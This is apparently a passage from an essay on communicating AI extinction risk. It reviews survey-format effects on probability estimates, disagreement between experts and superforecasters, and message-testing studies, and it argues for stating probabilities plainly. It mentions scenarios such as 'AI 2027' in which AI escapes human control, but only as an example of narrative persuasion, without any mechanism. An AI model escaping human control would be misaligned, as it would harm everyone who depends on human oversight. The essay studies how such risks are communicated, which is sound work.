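
| Median estimate for 2100 | In percentages | As "1 in X", after seeing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

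The second estimate for AI is 600,000 times smaller than the first. It implies about 270 expected deaths, which would make AI a minor hazard, instead of 160 million, which would make it one of the most serious dangers in the world.

The format and the examples changed together, so nobody knows which mattered more. People who want to say "very unlikely" may write 1% or 2% because they rarely use smaller percentages. Karger suspects that many don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. The examples may also have lowered the answers. When the institute removed the least likely examples in a follow-up, several participants chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction from AI was as unlikely as anything on it.

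Separating the causes would take at least four groups, with each format tested both with and without examples. A fifth group could see a list that ended at something fairly common, such as the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash. Until someone publishes such a test, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is a safe summary of what the public believes. The graduates' answers were more stable in one respect. AI's median was 40% of the median for all causes in the first format and 50% in the second, so people may have a steadier sense of how AI compares with other dangers than of how likely any of them is. (Medians don't divide exactly, so this is only a rough comparison.)

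Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to his figure of roughly 1 in 50,000. One guess is weak evidence, and Karger says he doesn't know whether examples help on average.

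The institute had already planned research on the problem. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, its request for advice on that work, points out that people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight when asked about them. A survey question about extinction may therefore inflate the belief it is meant to measure. By 2024 Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on low and moderate probabilities. Early answers from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts, though Karger warned that this might not hold up. The researchers can check accuracy because they ask about events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, but they can't check forecasts of extinction this way.

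### Whose probability?

A communicator who wants to quote specialists instead of the public still has to choose which specialists to quote. At the start of the tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, after the two groups had exchanged arguments, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points had halved, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Karger doesn't put much weight on the change, because news about AI during the tournament could also have changed the experts' forecasts.

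His institute then brought together 22 people with sharply different views. The concerned group put the risk at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours of work on the subject, participants largely understood each other's arguments but had hardly changed their estimates. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They expected the most informative one to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

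Much of this disagreement concerned timing. When the researchers asked about the next 1,000 years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics gave 30%. Such outcomes included extinction, but also the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. A headline about the chance "by 2100" makes the two groups' views look very far apart, while a headline without a date could hide that one group considers the risk far more urgent than the other does. Any quoted probability therefore needs its date and the exact outcome it refers to.

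The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. This is a reason not to treat their 0.38% as the neutral figure, but it doesn't justify adopting the experts' 3%, because someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

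Very small estimates have a further weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of a catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk from AI at 1 in 30 million, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1%. The possibility of a flaw alone then adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times the original estimate. Someone who reports 1 in 30 million is claiming to be extraordinarily sure of their reasoning, and few of the graduates can have meant that. But the formula doesn't support any particular higher number, since the 1% in this example is invented.

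### What messages about AI have done so far

Some critics worry that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, except for a control group, which read none.

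Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines had no consistent effect on concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, they rated it slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

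This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people less concerned about bias or misinformation. But the critics are partly worried that these risks compete for limited newspaper space, research money and lawmakers' time. The ratings don't capture that competition, because participants could rate every danger 9 out of 10 without having to choose between them. Participants also gave their ratings straight after reading the headlines, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of years of coverage.

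Other researchers have asked which warnings would get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, although they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

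The paper argues for mobilising the public, and the result is useful for that purpose. But it measures which messages people say they prefer when they see several side by side, which may differ from what they do after seeing one on its own. The study did not count signatures or letters. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message can lower a theme's score a lot, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health.

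Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction did poorly in their survey because people avoid thoughts of death, misjudge exponential growth and fail to connect the danger with their own lives, but the survey didn't test these explanations. They acknowledge that the 1983 film *The Day After* is an awkward case, since it influenced opinion by showing a nuclear war. Their explanation is that audiences then knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. That may be right, but it would mean that the obstacle is unfamiliarity and that people can face a message about mass death.

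*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the most favourable result for direct warnings. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University. He then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and took questions from the audience.

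About 180 people attended, and 89 completed a survey both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change sound like 20 points.

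| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Participants also became more confident in their estimates, which Kestin and Soares regard as consistent with genuine updating. But a persuasive talk would raise confidence whether or not its argument was sound.

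People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title differ from the general public. There was no control group, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions twice, or from wanting to agree with a speaker who was still in the room. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only afterwards, and people who had just changed their minds might have remembered knowing less about the topic than they did. The "experts" who lowered their estimates were two people. The survey suggests that an hour of argument can change the minds of interested newcomers, at least in the short term.

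### Borrowing from charity research

**Comparison with other dangers.** In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in July 2023, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Everyone polled read the same sentence, so the results can't show whether the comparison works, though they are sometimes quoted as proof that it does. Testing the comparison would require a second group who read the statement without the mention of pandemics and nuclear war.

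The sentence also groups AI with other serious dangers without comparing their magnitudes, so readers don't learn how many people each might kill or how likely each is. Studies of charities suggest that side-by-side numbers would work better, provided they include both deaths and probabilities. A table with only probabilities would make a pandemic that kills 1% of humanity look as bad as an equally likely extinction. People can also agree that something is *a* priority without placing it above anything else. In Coleman and colleagues' study, people who had to rank eight issues put extinction sixth.

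*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends giving a probability in more than one format, such as 5% and 5 in every 100 people. It also warns against mixing denominators, so the tournament's medians should appear as 300 in 10,000 and 38 in 10,000. These frequencies are an awkward fit for extinction because there is only one Earth. A writer can ask readers to imagine 10,000 worlds in our position, but it is unknown whether this helps them, and the paper's advice comes from other kinds of risk.

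**Scenarios with statistics.** Forecasters have written detailed stories of how AI might escape human control, such as *AI 2027*. These stories make extinction easier to picture, as a photograph of one child does for famine. The evidence on combining such stories with numbers comes almost entirely from charity appeals and general persuasion. Extinction scenarios can also mislead because the events they describe may never happen. Each added step makes a plot easier to picture but less likely, and a plot with five steps, each with a 70% chance of following from the last, has only a 17% chance overall. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* similarly complained that a scenario can be vivid and easy to discuss without being where the greatest risk lies. A scenario should therefore come with an estimate of the probability of extinction by *any* route and a plain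 statement that the story is one route among many.

Messages about extinction risk could name a concrete measure, such as independent testing of powerful models, and explain which failure it would catch. Donors gave more when Oxfam told them about clean water in a West African village, but the analogy with charity is weak because successful prevention leaves nothing to see. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they didn't vary the action itself.

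Concrete proposals may still have an advantage when people disagree about the odds. Karger suggests that forecasters whose risk estimates differ tenfold might all support making AI companies legally liable for harm. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test. If it is right, a campaign could spend less effort on changing people's estimates of the risk.

**Structured deliberation.** There is direct evidence on deliberation about AI. In the tournament and the later project, long, careful argument barely changed the views of people who had already made up their minds, while the Harvard event suggests that newcomers change their views more easily. None of this tested whether deliberation makes people respond to *scale*. The evidence for veil-of-ignorance reasoning comes from other kinds of decision, and anyone applying it to extinction would first have to decide whether people not yet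 born belong behind the veil.

### Should a warning frighten people?

A 2023 *Nature* editorial said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for discussion of actual risks instead. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the larger a potential disaster, the less probable it needs to be to deserve serious attention. It compares people who warn about AI with the engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986.

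Critics can object that the engineers had evidence about their rocket, whereas probabilities for AI are guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that this is a difference of degree, because risk managers routinely rely on imprecise and contested expert judgment, and doing nothing is also a choice. Another objection is that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone can forbid anything by inventing a big enough catastrophe. The reply is that the probabilities claimed for AI are not tiny. This works for 3% and 0.38% but would not work for 1 in 30 million. The defence of these warnings therefore depends on the probability, which is the number people find hardest to state.

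This argument justifies taking the subject seriously, which is easier to justify than fear. The case for emotive messages is that a flat tone also misleads. Large numbers arouse little feeling by themselves, so a reader who is calmly told that everyone might die will probably feel nothing, which is hardly a more accurate response than alarm. If specialists put the chance at a few per cent, some fear is appropriate.

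The case against emotive messages is that fear isn't proportional to the size of the harm. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the availability heuristic, by which people judge an event more likely when examples come to mind easily, and they recommend using it to draw attention to AI. But a frightening film about extinction would then raise viewers' estimates of its probability without giving them any evidence. Specialists disagree about that probability, by a factor of 250 in one project. Emotive messages lead audiences to take a side in this dispute, and those who know least about the subject are likely to be the easiest to sway. Such messages could also reduce trust. Even if the risk this century is 3%, there is a 97% chance that AI won't have killed everyone by 2100, and people who were frightened into expecting extinction may not believe the next warning.

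The defenders are right about harm. Hardly anyone disputes that the death of every living person would be terrible, so a writer may describe it as vividly as the facts allow. Schubert and colleagues got many people to think about the loss of humanity's future with a four-sentence reminder that contained no frightening imagery. The critics are right about probability, which should be given separately, in plain figures, with the range of expert opinion. Fear of the harm will still somewhat affect how likely readers think extinction is, but they can check that impression against the figures.

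### Would the message change if the risk were smaller?

One way to tell informing from persuading is to ask how concerned the audience would be if the true risk were a thousandth of the current estimate. "AI could kill everyone" would be just as true and just as alarming at 0.003% as at 3%. A message about jobs would be equally effective if the risk of extinction were zero. It may inform people well about employment, but a campaigner who uses it to win support for measures against extinction is relying on a concern unrelated to the size of that risk.

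The Harvard event looks doubtful by this standard. The audience arrived with a median estimate of around 50%. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. The audience may have had reasons for a higher figure, because the researchers answered more than two years earlier and weren't asked to assume that companies would be unimpeded. But an event meant only to inform people would have told them about this gap and might well have lowered their estimates. Soares came to argue a case, which is a legitimate way to present a book, and the audience survey measured how well he persuaded people.

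A message that passes might read: "In a 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100 at 3 in 100. Forecasters with strong records put it at about 4 in 1,000. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people and end any future for humanity." If later estimates fell to 1 in 100,000, the first two sentences would change and a careful reader would worry less, but the last sentence, which describes the harm, should stay the same.

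None of these message tests shows whether real readers would worry less, because each kept the stated risk fixed or didn't state one. To find out, researchers could tell some people that the risk is 3%, others 0.03% and others 0.0003%, and separately vary whether the disaster would kill 8 million people or 8 billion. Each person would read either a plain message or an emotive one, then say how much the government should spend on prevention. If the emotive message raised proposed spending by the same amount in every group, it would be increasing concern without making people more sensitive to either the probability or the death toll. If people who read it proposed spending as much to prevent a 0.0003% risk as a 3% one, it would be making their judgment worse.
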